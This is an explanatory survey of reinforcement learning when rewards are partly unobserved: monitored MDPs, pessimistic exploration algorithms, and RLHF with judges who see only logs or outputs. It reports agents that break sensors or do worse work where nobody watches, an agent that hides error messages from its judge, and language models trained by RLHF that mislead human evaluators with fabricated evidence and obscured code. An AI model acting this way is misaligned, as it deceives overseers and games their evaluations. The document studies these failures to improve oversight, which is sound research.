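The problem is a partial monitoring game with 2K actions, because the agent can choose each of the K arms with or without looking, and it sees either the reward or a blank. Krueger and colleagues place it in the "hard" class of such games, where regret grows faster than in the "easy" class that includes the ordinary bandit. The difference comes from arms that are nearly equal. If two arms have average rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, the agent needs roughly 10,000 observations to tell them apart. In the ordinary bandit, each wrong choice loses only 0.01, so 10,000 of them lose 100. If each look subtracts 0.1 from the reward, 10,000 looks lose 1,000, and the loss per look doesn't shrink as the arms get closer. An agent that guesses loses 0.005 per round on average, so looking is worthwhile only if more than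 200,000 rounds remain.

The best strategy is to observe the reward for some number of rounds and then stop observing for good. A round without an observation leaves the agent with the same information and less time to use it, so if observing isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later. Finding the right time to stop is difficult because, even for arms with rewards of 0 or 1, an exact calculation for K arms and n rounds covers on the order of n^(2K) situations, which is 10^18 for three arms and 1,000 rounds.

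An agent that takes the shortcut of valuing observations of the reward one at a time stops observing too early. Suppose a hotel's booking program knows that its usual room pleases 70% of guests. It knows nothing about a new type of room, so it treats every satisfaction rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. One satisfied guest would raise its estimate for the new room to 67%, which is still below 70%. Asking one guest therefore can't change the program's choice, so a program that values answers one at a time never asks anyone. But two satisfied guests would raise the estimate to 75%. This happens with probability 1/3, so asking two guests raises the satisfaction rate of later guests by an average of 1.7 percentage points.

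Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that looks further ahead. It estimates how many consecutive observations the second-best arm would need to overtake the best one. The agent keeps observing only while the total cost of those observations is below some multiple of the loss it expects from committing now. In tests over 10,000 rounds, with costs of 2 and 50 per observation, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across the two costs.

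When actions also move the agent between states, it has to decide in which states to observe the reward. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a player learns nothing useful from the reward for being there. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) tests an agent in a "long Y", a corridor that forks only at its far end. The agent passes through the corridor whatever it does, so only the rewards in the two states after the fork are worth observing. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which the fork comes at the start. There the agent should observe the reward in every state, since all of them are relevant to its first choice. The agent can also learn how its actions move it between states without observing rewards, so it may do best to learn this first and observe rewards afterwards.

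### Looking at the reward and looking at the state

Observing the reward tells the agent how good an action was, which helps only with later decisions, whereas observing the state before acting helps with the current one. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* that as the agent's estimates of the average rewards improve, it observes rewards less and less, and eventually almost never. But it may need to keep observing the state indefinitely, even with a perfect model of the world, because the state keeps changing randomly.

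The heated room example involves only the second kind of look, because the controller already has the owner's scoring rule and has nothing to learn about rewards. Seeing whether the room is occupied would still raise the owner's expected utility by an average of 2.6 per decision. After a high sensor reading, a look raises it from 6.8 to 8, because it saves the fuel in the one case in five when nobody is there. After a low reading, a look raises it from −2 to 2. If each look reduces utility by 2, the controller should therefore look only after a low reading. Expected utility is then 3.4 per decision, compared with 3.0 if the controller always looks and 2.4 if it never does.

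In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), an agent whose observations have a cost should maximise its *costed return*, the discounted sum of its rewards minus the cost of its observations. The paper's agent learned about as fast as standard methods that observe the state at every step, and it achieved a higher costed return.

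Letting an agent look at the hidden part of the state can also make an unknown world easier to learn. In the worst case, the number of samples an agent needs to learn a POMDP grows exponentially with the length of a run. Gao and colleagues prove that a polynomial number is enough if the agent can choose to see the hidden part exactly. Their proof covers problems that have finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the visible part of the state.

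### The monitor as a second process

Active reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can see any reward by accepting a penalty. This is often untrue in a home. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot whose owner and smart sensors score its chores. The owner goes out, some rooms have no sensors, and sensors break. If the robot spills water while the owner is away, nobody complains, but the spill is just as bad. A robot that treated a missing score as zero would have a reason to do its worst work in unwatched rooms, or to break the sensors.

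In Parisi and colleagues' model, the environment produces the reward for the spill immediately, and the monitor shows or hides it. One could instead model the spill as a delayed reward that arrives when the owner comes home to a wet floor. That reward would depend on what happened hours earlier, so either it would no longer be Markovian or the state would have to include a record of every mishap.

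A *monitored Markov decision process*, or Mon-MDP, has two parts, the environment and the monitor, each with its own states, actions and rewards. *Beyond Optimism* gives a small example, a corridor with a button.

| | Environment | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| State | The agent's cell | On or off |
| Actions | Move left or right | Push the button or do nothing |
| Reward | The value of a coin | −1 per step while on |

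At each step the agent sees both states and chooses both actions. The environment produces a reward rᴱ and the monitor produces a reward rᴹ, which is usually a cost. The agent always sees rᴹ. In place of rᴱ it receives the output of the *monitor function*, which depends on rᴱ and on the monitor's state and action. The output may be the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobserved". The agent's task is to maximise the expected value of

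Σₜ γ^(t−1) (rᴱₜ + rᴹₜ),

which includes every environment reward, seen or unseen. What the monitor does next can depend on the environment as well as on the agent's monitor action. A sensor in the kitchen, for instance, only helps when the robot is in the kitchen.

This definition allows the monitor function to return any number, so the theory also assumes that the monitor is *truthful*, meaning it returns either the true reward or ⊥.

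### Why optimism fails

Most learning agents explore by *optimism*. The agent starts with high estimates for everything it hasn't tried and chooses whatever has the highest estimate. The reward it observes either confirms the estimate or lowers it, in which case the agent tries something else. Both results are useful, and many optimistic methods are provably efficient in ordinary MDPs.

*Beyond Optimism* shows how this can fail. The agent starts one cell from the left end of the corridor, with a small coin at the left end, a large coin at the right end, and the monitor off. Suppose the small coin is worth 1 and the large one 10, but the agent initially assumes that each is worth 10. Suppose also that the right coin is five steps away, that γ = 0.9, and that a run ends when the agent reaches a coin. The agent then values the left coin at 10 and the right coin at 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, so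 it goes left.

With the monitor off, the agent now sees ⊥ instead of the reward of 1. Its estimate for the left coin stays at 10, so it goes left on every later run, earning 1 each time when it could have earned 6.6. In an ordinary MDP, it would see the reward of 1, lower its estimate and try the right coin on the next run. Pushing the button would reveal the mistake, but it has a cost and, by the agent's estimates, no benefit.

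Richer feedback in the empty cells doesn't help. If each one gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin, the agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties soonest. Filling in unseen rewards from a learned model doesn't help either, since the model can't become accurate until the agent has seen some rewards. *Posterior sampling*, another popular method, draws a possible world at random according to the agent's beliefs and chooses the best actions for that world. It fails for the same reason as optimism if pushing the button is a bad move in every world the agent considers possible.

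The remedy in *Beyond Optimism*, called Directed-E², separates exploring from seeking reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each joint state of environment and monitor. If the lowest count is too small relative to the logarithm of the time elapsed, the agent goes to that state and tries the action. Otherwise it takes the action it currently estimates to be best. The agent therefore ends up pushing the button because it has rarely pushed it. Directed-E² finds the best policy in the long run if every reward is sometimes observable, but it puts as much effort into exploring state-action pairs that couldn't matter as into those that could.

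### Monitored MBIE-EB

Kazemipour and colleagues build a more selective method on an older algorithm for ordinary MDPs, Model-Based Interval Estimation with Exploration Bonus (MBIE-EB). MBIE-EB estimates rewards and transitions from experience, then adds a bonus of β/√N to the estimated reward of any action it has tried N times in a given state. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one try and 0.1 after a hundred. The algorithm then computes and follows the best policy for the model with these inflated rewards. The monitored version makes three changes.

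**Separate bonuses.** The agent doesn't know the environment's rewards, the monitor's rewards or how the joint state changes, and each of these gets its own bonus. The score for a joint action a in a joint state s is

R̄ᴱ + βᴱ/√N(sᴱ, aᴱ) + R̄ᴹ + βᴹ/√N(sᴹ, aᴹ) + β/√N(s, a),

where R̄ᴱ and R̄ᴹ are the average rewards seen so far. The count N(sᴱ, aᴱ) goes up only when the agent has seen the environment's reward. A thousand unseen coins leave it at zero.

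**Pessimism about rewards never seen.** If a reward can never be observed, its count stays at zero and its bonus never shrinks, so the agent would keep returning to the state that gives it forever. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore assign the lowest possible value to any reward the agent has never seen. The agent then avoids actions with unseen rewards unless they are worthwhile even in the worst case.

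**Episodes for observing.** Pessimism creates a new problem, because the agent now avoids actions whose rewards it could have seen with a little persistence. The algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes in which the agent ignores its normal objective. In these "observe" episodes it earns points for seeing rewards that it has never seen before. The points for a joint action equal the highest plausible chance that the action will reveal such a reward. After n failures in a row, this chance is

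1 − exp(−k/n),

where k sets the level of confidence. With k = 3, the formula gives the chance at which n straight failures would still happen 5% of the time. That is 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards that never appear.

In the remaining "optimise" episodes, the agent follows the best policy for the pessimistic model. The number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With the setting used in the experiments, roughly the first 1,460 episodes are all observe episodes, but only about 1,850 of the first 10,000 are.

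In the corridor, the observe episodes give the agent a reason to push the button and then visit both coins. Once it has seen their rewards, it goes to the large coin in the optimise episodes, with the monitor off.

### The best policy when some rewards stay hidden

If the agent can never see some of its rewards, many Mon-MDPs fit everything it could observe. They have the same states, transitions and monitor, and differ only in the hidden rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues pick out the worst of them, in which every hidden reward has its minimum value. They call a policy *minimax-optimal* if it is the best for that worst case. When no reward is permanently hidden, only one Mon-MDP fits, so the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal one.

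This standard can rule out the best action. In the example with the snake and the treasure, the agent never goes left, even if the treasure is there. How much that matters depends on the stakes. In the paper's benchmarks, treasure is worth 1, gold 0.1 and a snake −10, so going left beats taking the gold on average only if the chance of treasure is above 92%, and pessimism is sensible for almost anyone. If the worst outcome were an empty room worth 0, going left would be better whenever the chance was above 10%, but the agent would still not go left. A designer who has some evidence about the hidden rewards has to build it into the problem, for example by raising the minimum reward, because the algorithm ignores probabilities that observations can't inform.

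The main theorem limits how long the agent performs badly. With probability at least 1 − δ, its policy is within ε of minimax-optimal on all but about

|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and actions and H is the longest an episode can last. The new quantity is ρ, the smallest chance of seeing a reward among the chances that aren't zero. If the monitor shows some reward only 5% of the time instead of always, the bound is 20 times larger. Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler bandit setting that no algorithm can essentially improve on this dependence on ρ. The other terms are less tight, and the bound is no guide to actual running times. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000.

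### What the experiments found

Kazemipour and colleagues compared their algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, with Directed-E² on 48 combinations of small environments and monitors. Some monitors work at random, some reveal a reward on request but impose a penalty of 0.2, and one reveals nothing until the agent enters the correct sequence of actions. Monitored MBIE-EB did significantly better on 43 of the 48 combinations and about equally well on the other five.

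Another environment, Bottleneck, included cells whose reward of −10 the agent could never see. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid these cells and reach the treasure, even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time. Directed-E² kept visiting the bad cells because its reward model starts with random values close to zero, and nothing it observed corrected them. The comparison is somewhat harsh on Directed-E², which does eventually reach the minimax-optimal policy if its model starts with pessimistic values. Even then it was slower than Monitored MBIE-EB, especially with monitors that have many states.

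The researchers also tested the algorithm with parts removed. Without pessimism, the agent never stopped visiting the unobservable cells. Without the observe episodes, it did well when the monitor always worked but failed when the monitor worked only 5% of the time, because it had given up on rewards that it would have seen with more tries.

An agent often knows how its monitor works before it starts. The owner of a household robot, for example, can tell it which rooms have sensors and how reliable they are. When Kazemipour and colleagues gave the agent a full description of the 5% monitor, it found the minimax-optimal policy in 30% fewer steps on average. It no longer had to estimate its chances of seeing a reward through repeated failures, and could go straight to the places where it might see one. Adding states to the monitor also no longer slowed the agent down.

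All these environments are grids or short chains, and the algorithm works by counting visits to each state. The researchers also tuned its settings by hand for each environment.

### Guessing unseen rewards from similar cases

An agent can't rely on counting its visits to each state when there are too many states to revisit. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, by Mohammedalamen and Bowling, studies a robot that waters eight plants in a ten-by-ten room, a task with more than 10^18 states. The robot scores 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. Mohammedalamen and Bowling train a neural network to predict the environment's reward from the rewards the robot has seen. The robot then learns from these predictions at every step, whether or not it saw the reward.

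In one test, the robot could ask to see its reward, with 0.2 deducted for each request. With the reward model, it soon learned to water the plants and stop asking. When the researchers instead recorded every unseen reward as zero, the robot asked at every step until training ended, because watering a dry plant appeared to be worth 0 if it didn't ask and 0.8 if it did. A robot that learned only from the steps with visible rewards kept asking whenever it watered a plant.

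In another test, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is unsolvable by the theory's definition, because no observation rules out the possibility that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot still watered both halves almost equally well. Its network generalised from the plants on the left to similar plants on the right, which worked because both needed the same treatment.

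The same assumption failed when the researchers added cacti to the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus carried a one-point penalty that the robot never saw. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although its observations marked them as a different type. The paper calls this *overgeneralisation*. A count-based pessimistic agent would have avoided watering the cacti, but it would also have avoided watering the plants in that half.

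Mohammedalamen and Bowling address this by making the agent more cautious the more uncertain it is. They train 500 reward models from different random starting points, repeatedly draw ten of them, and improve the policy according to the one that gives it the lowest score. In this test, the robot saw the results of watering plants and cacti on the left and encountered some new species on the right. With a single reward model, it watered one of the new species 4.0 times per episode, compared with 3.3 times for ordinary plants on the left. That species' code in the robot's observations was the exact opposite of the cactus's, so the network apparently predicted a higher reward for watering it than for watering ordinary plants. The cautious policy cut this watering to about a fifth and watered the ordinary plants slightly more than before.

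This caution works only if the models' predictions differ in unfamiliar cases. If all 500 make the same wrong prediction, taking the worst of ten will not reveal the error. The cautious robot would also fail to water a new species that needed it. The version of the paper presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026 adds a formal definition of overgeneralisation, but keeps the assumption that every reward the robot sees is true.

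### Looks that change the outcome

In a Mon-MDP, switching the monitor on can cost something, but it doesn't alter what happens in the environment. Many real looks do. Opening an oven, for instance, cools the cake. Gao and colleagues model an agent that chooses at each step whether to measure the hidden part of the state and then how to act, where measuring can make later states worse. If b is the agent's belief about the hidden state u, the advantage of measuring is

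E[V₁(u) − V₀(u)] + (E[V₀(u)] − V₀(b)),

where the averages are over b, and V₁ and V₀ are the best values the agent can achieve from then on with and without the side effects of measuring. The second part is the immediate benefit of knowing the state, which is never negative. The first part is the delayed effect, and it can outweigh the benefit. In the heated room, the immediate benefit of a look is 1.2 after a high reading and 4 after a low one. If opening the door to look lets out enough warmth to cost the owner 5 later on, the controller should never look.

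A learning algorithm was tested on simulations of HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk. The simulations used data from 42 participants. The reward is the user's commitment to being active, which is hidden. The app can measure it with a survey, but too many surveys reduce the user's engagement and make later suggestions less effective.

When surveys did no harm, a program that sent one every day did best, and the program that learned when to ask did almost as well. With the larger of two levels of harm, never asking did best because it avoided having to discover the harm. The learning program started out worse but was gaining faster by the end. With the smaller level of harm, the learning program clearly beat both asking every day and never asking, if the right suggestion depended enough on the user's commitment. Never asking also became much worse when the researchers removed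 a clue that was available without a survey, the number of times a day that users were active without a prompt.

### Monitors that report a wrong number

The proofs for Mon-MDPs hold only if the monitor is truthful. Monitored MBIE-EB averages all the rewards the monitor has shown for each environment state and action. If an action's true reward is −10 but a faulty sensor reports +10 half the time, the average settles at 0. Each false report also raises the count, which shrinks the exploration bonus, so the agent becomes more confident in the wrong value as it sees more data. Its pessimism gives no protection, because it applies only to rewards the agent has never seen. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) found that standard learning methods do badly with such errors even under strong simplifying assumptions. A missing reward leaves the agent's uncertainty intact,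 so a designer who doubts a sensor may do better to have it report nothing.

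## Learning the objective from people who see only part of the outcome

When the monitor is a person who judges from a log or a video, their errors follow a pattern, because they give the same score to every outcome that leaves the same record. An agent trained on those scores can raise them by improving the outcome or by changing what the person sees.

### What the person knows and sees

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would explain the actions. The method assumes that the person knows the objective, sees the relevant state and acts almost optimally. Even then, it can't identify the reward exactly. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal.

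People often act before they know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the viewer's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, a program that always recommends the viewer's previous choice will do almost as well as the viewer. But the paper proves that, under this assumption alone, no program can reliably learn how much the viewer likes each of the other genres. Learning this requires a stronger assumption, such as a known formula linking the viewer's choices to their current opinion of each genre.

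The person may also have seen something that the record leaves out. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical example in which doctors give Treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to the rest. If the data set omits blood pressure, the usual methods infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, although the data are equally consistent with every decision having been correct.

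Benac and colleagues assume the doctors' decisions were close to optimal and ask how much information must be missing from the record. Their algorithm fits one reward function to the whole record and holds it fixed. It then looks for the smallest adjustment to each patient's rewards that makes the recorded treatments look optimal. In their experiments, the adjustments were larger when more information was missing, and leaving out unimportant features had little effect. An analyst can't use the adjustments to recover the blood pressure readings, but can use them to tell when not to trust the record. If the doctors did make mistakes, the algorithm will count those as missing information too.

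In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act in the same world and share a reward function that only the person knows. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that the machine's task resembles a POMDP in which the objective is the hidden part of the state. The person's actions are evidence about the objective, so the person has a reason to teach. For example, someone who would normally take the nearest mug might walk past it to the blue one so that the robot learns which mug to fetch tomorrow. Such teaching can be much more efficient than ordinary demonstration, but it can also go badly wrong if the robot misinterprets it, for example by concluding that the person likes walking.

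In preference comparison, the usual form of RLHF, people need to know which of two runs turned out better, but not how to do the task. The standard analysis assumes that they see everything relevant in both runs.

### How the outcome looks to the judge

Leon Lang and colleagues drop that assumption in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Let s be a whole run, meaning the sequence of states the agent passes through, and let G(s) be its return. In the standard model, a judge who compares runs s and s′ prefers s with probability

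σ(β[G(s) − G(s′)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The number β measures how consistent the judge is. With β = 1, the judge prefers a run whose return is higher by 2 88% of the time. Given enough comparisons, the learner can use these percentages to calculate the difference in return between any two runs. This determines G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

Now suppose the judge sees only a record o of each run, such as a log. The judge has a belief B(s | o) about which run produced the record, and compares the expected returns under that belief:

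σ(β[Σₛ B(s | o) G(s) − Σₛ B(s | o′) G(s)]).

The belief can be any probability distribution, sensible or not. The learner doesn't know about it and applies the standard formula. If each run s always leaves the same record O(s), the learner ends up with

G_obs(s) = Σₛ′ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

again up to a constant. This is the return as it looks to the judge, a perceived reward that uses the judge's beliefs instead of the agent's. Write J(π) for the average true return of a policy π and J_obs(π) for its average return as it looks to the judge. RLHF then selects the policy with the highest J_obs. So does direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

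The judge *overestimates* a run by E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and *underestimates* it by E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). Let Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) be the averages of these errors when the agent follows π, and let π\* be the policy that is truly best. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with π\*:

- *Deceptive inflation*: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π\*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π\*). The policy looks better than the best one, and the judge overestimates it more.
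- *Overjustification*: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π\*) and J(π) < J(π\*). The judge underestimates the policy less, but it achieves less.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Overjustification leaves the judge better informed, but it can take time from more useful work. The researchers compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser describing last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have been enough and left time to plan the next step.

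They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF selects a policy π that isn't truly best and the best policy π\* doesn't look best to the judge. The proof takes a few lines. For any policy, the gap between appearance and truth is

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

Since π looks better than π\* but is worse, its gap must be larger. Subtracting one gap from the other gives

[Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁺(π\*)] + [Ē⁻(π\*) − Ē⁻(π)] > 0,

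so at least one bracket is positive. A positive first bracket means deceptive inflation, and a positive second bracket means overjustification.

The theorem doesn't limit how much the person loses, and a developer can't detect a bad policy from the judge's errors alone. The researchers construct cases in which the judge overestimates the best available policy, and others in which the judge underestimates a policy that is still far from the best.

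### A hidden error message

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The judge sees only the log. A run is worth 1 if the agent installs only the drivers, 11 if it also installs CUDA, and −4 if it tries to install CUDA and fails. The agent can also add a command that discards error messages but keeps success messages. The judge dislikes this, so a hidden failure is worth −5 rather than −4.

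If a log mentions only the drivers, either the agent stopped there or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. If the judge thinks these equally likely, the judge values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The table shows the average returns in two cases. In the first, the judge holds this belief and CUDA installs successfully half the time. In the second, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time and the judge is 90% sure that such a log hides a failure.

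| Policy | True return, 50% success | As it looks, 50% suspicion | True return, 10% success | As it looks, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the less suspicious judge, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the judge overestimates that policy by 1.5 on average and evaluates the honest one correctly. Once the judge is more than 5/6 sure that a silent log hides a failure, it rates the policy that logs errors highest. In simulations, the trained agent switched to logging errors exactly where the formula predicts.

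In the other case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but a suspicious judge would assume that a log with no CUDA output hides a failed installation. RLHF therefore leads to overjustification: the agent tries to install CUDA and shows any errors, even though the attempt will probably fail. When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy. Trying CUDA and hiding the errors always looks better to the judge than stopping, because a failure leaves the same log as stopping and the judge can see a success.

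Missing output can also hide a success, as in another example, where a successful installation of NumPy, a library for numerical computing, produces no message by default. If the judge is 90% sure that no message means success, the agent learns to skip the installation. If the judge is only 10% sure, the agent learns to print a long log that the judge would rather not read.

### When the judge knows the policy

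The gap between J_obs and J disappears if the judge knows the agent's policy, knows how the world responds to the agent's actions and reasons perfectly from both. Suppose the judge knows that the agent always tries to install CUDA and always hides errors. A log that mentions only the drivers then shows that the installation failed, so the judge values it at −5. With a 50% chance of success, the judge values the policy at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which is its true return. As with an agent's own perceived reward, correct beliefs make the judge's valuation right on average. This holds even for a judge who sees nothing and calculates what the policy will achieve.

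The same belief would be wrong about an agent that stops after the drivers, which leaves the same log and earns 1. The judge would need a different belief for each policy, but a reward model gives each log a single score. Shapiro and Shachter's recipe avoids this by letting x include everything the agent does. The judge's log does not show whether the agent discarded the errors, the one action that matters. Collecting new judgements as the policy changes would help only if the judges noticed how the policy had changed.

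Sometimes no answers from the judge could teach the agent to make the choice the judge wants. Suppose an agent can choose A, B or C, that B and C leave the same record, and that C occasionally turns into A by accident. If the judge answers in favour of the shared record over A's, B looks best because it produces that record every time. If the judge answers in favour of A's record, A looks best. The agent never learns to choose C, even if the judge wants C.

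### What feedback reveals when beliefs are known

Part of the trouble is that the learner uses the wrong formula for the judge's choices. Lang and colleagues next suppose that the learner knows the judge's beliefs and uses the right one. With unlimited comparisons, a return function G̃ fits all the feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to a set called the *ambiguity*. A change G′ belongs to this set if it meets two conditions. Its average under the judge's belief must be zero for every record, so that it never affects a choice. It must also be the return of some reward function on states, because the judge's returns are sums of such rewards. In symbols, the ambiguity is ker B ∩ im Γ, where the matrix B averages returns over the judge's beliefs and Γ turns rewards into returns.

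The judge's feedback in the CUDA example is dangerously ambiguous, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent added the command that discards errors. Suppose the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely. Success is worth 11 in both, but the feedback would be the same if it were worth 111 with the command and −89 without it, since the average is still 11. A learner that inferred those values would train the agent to add the command every time.

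The ambiguity can be zero even when the judge sees only part of the outcome, as it is when the judge sees everything. In the NumPy example, a silent log could mean that the agent succeeded or that it skipped the installation. But the judge also compares runs whose logs have only one possible explanation, and those comparisons determine the return for skipping. The learner can then work out the return for silent success from the return for skipping and the average return for the silent log.

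The researchers tested this in four versions of the two examples, with a simulated judge whose beliefs and choice probabilities the learner knew exactly. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four. The corrected method found it in three, although in one of those the theory still left an ambiguity and the researchers attributed the success to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. The correction can also produce worse policies than standard RLHF, because some return functions that fit the feedback lead to such policies.

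In practice, the learner doesn't know exactly what a judge believes, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a computer's state. When the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) relaxes the requirement further by letting the learner use a broader model that "covers" the judge's true one, meaning that it can represent the same returns and the same judgements. If the broader model leaves no ambiguity, the feedback still determines the true return, but a broader model may leave more ambiguity.

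Judges also have beliefs about what the agent will do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives an example in which a judge prefers the quicker of two paths because they assume the trained agent will behave optimally. If the agent can't do so, preferring the slower path would have produced a better policy. A study with human participants confirmed that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities affect their preferences.

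So far the learner has known the state, and only the judge has had partial information. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that has only noisy observations. The learner estimates a POMDP from recorded runs, uses it to compute belief states, and fits a reward to people's comparisons in terms of those beliefs. Errors in the model cause errors in the beliefs, which distort the reward. More comparisons reduce part of the error in the reward, but not the part that depends on the model's accuracy.

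This guarantee needs the belief errors not to build up from step to step. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded on average if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Here κ_P measures how much the probabilities of the next state overlap when the agent starts from different states, and κ_Φ does the same for the sensor readings that different states produce. Both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). The conveyor line that jams with probability 0.1 and clears with probability 0.3 has κ_P = 0.4, so the condition holds only if κ_Φ is above about 0.78. A sensor that is equally accurate in both states would have to be right less than 61% of the time. The condition excludes better sensors because updating on an informative reading can magnify an error in the model. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so beliefs may well stay accurate with a good sensor, but the theorem doesn't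 guarantee it.

### Evidence from language models

The clearest evidence that real judges have this problem comes from a study in which they could have seen everything, given enough time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions from each task. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers about passages, with three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

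For the questions, the researchers used one reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and another from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the data set. This was close to what people did in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between the reward and people's ratings was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's ratings.

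| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions the model could answer doesn't explain it. The judges also remained careful. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward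 was the cause.

The trained models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges had to rely on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the data set's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's. The trained model's program still passed every test the judge wrote, while the original model's program failed the first.

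The models were small, at about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test judges with different levels of skill. But the results show that an outcome can be hidden from a judge even when all of it is on the screen.

Later work raises doubts about the judgements themselves. The choice formula assumes that people have stable preferences, which their comparisons reveal. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), participants compared texts and the experimenter secretly swapped some of their choices. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Language models used as judges detected almost every swap when their earlier reasoning was in view, but missed more than half when it was removed. Wu also corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed the standard measure of accuracy,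 so a developer who watched only that measure would have missed the damage.

If the judge doesn't have time to read the full record, someone else can. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a second language model to read the record and report any deception it finds. A fixed verifier then checks the report. The second model scores c for exposing real deception, 0 for correctly finding none and −c for anything else, and the agent loses reward in proportion to that score. If the verifier is always right and the penalties outweigh the gains from deception, the agent's best policy is to be honest. A fallible verifier can be enough if its average error on any report is below c/2. The correct scores for right and wrong reports differ by at least c, so errors that small can't make a wrong report score higher on average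 than a right one.

Li and colleagues tested the method on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative. On a simulated shopping site, it raised the rate of success without deception by 39.8%. The gains persisted when the second model was weaker than the agent. But the method only works on deception that leaves evidence in the record.

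### Assistants with a reason to hide things

An agent trained by RLHF may hide information because this raises its score. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that shares the person's goals would ever do the same. They extend assistance games to settings where neither the person nor the assistant sees everything.

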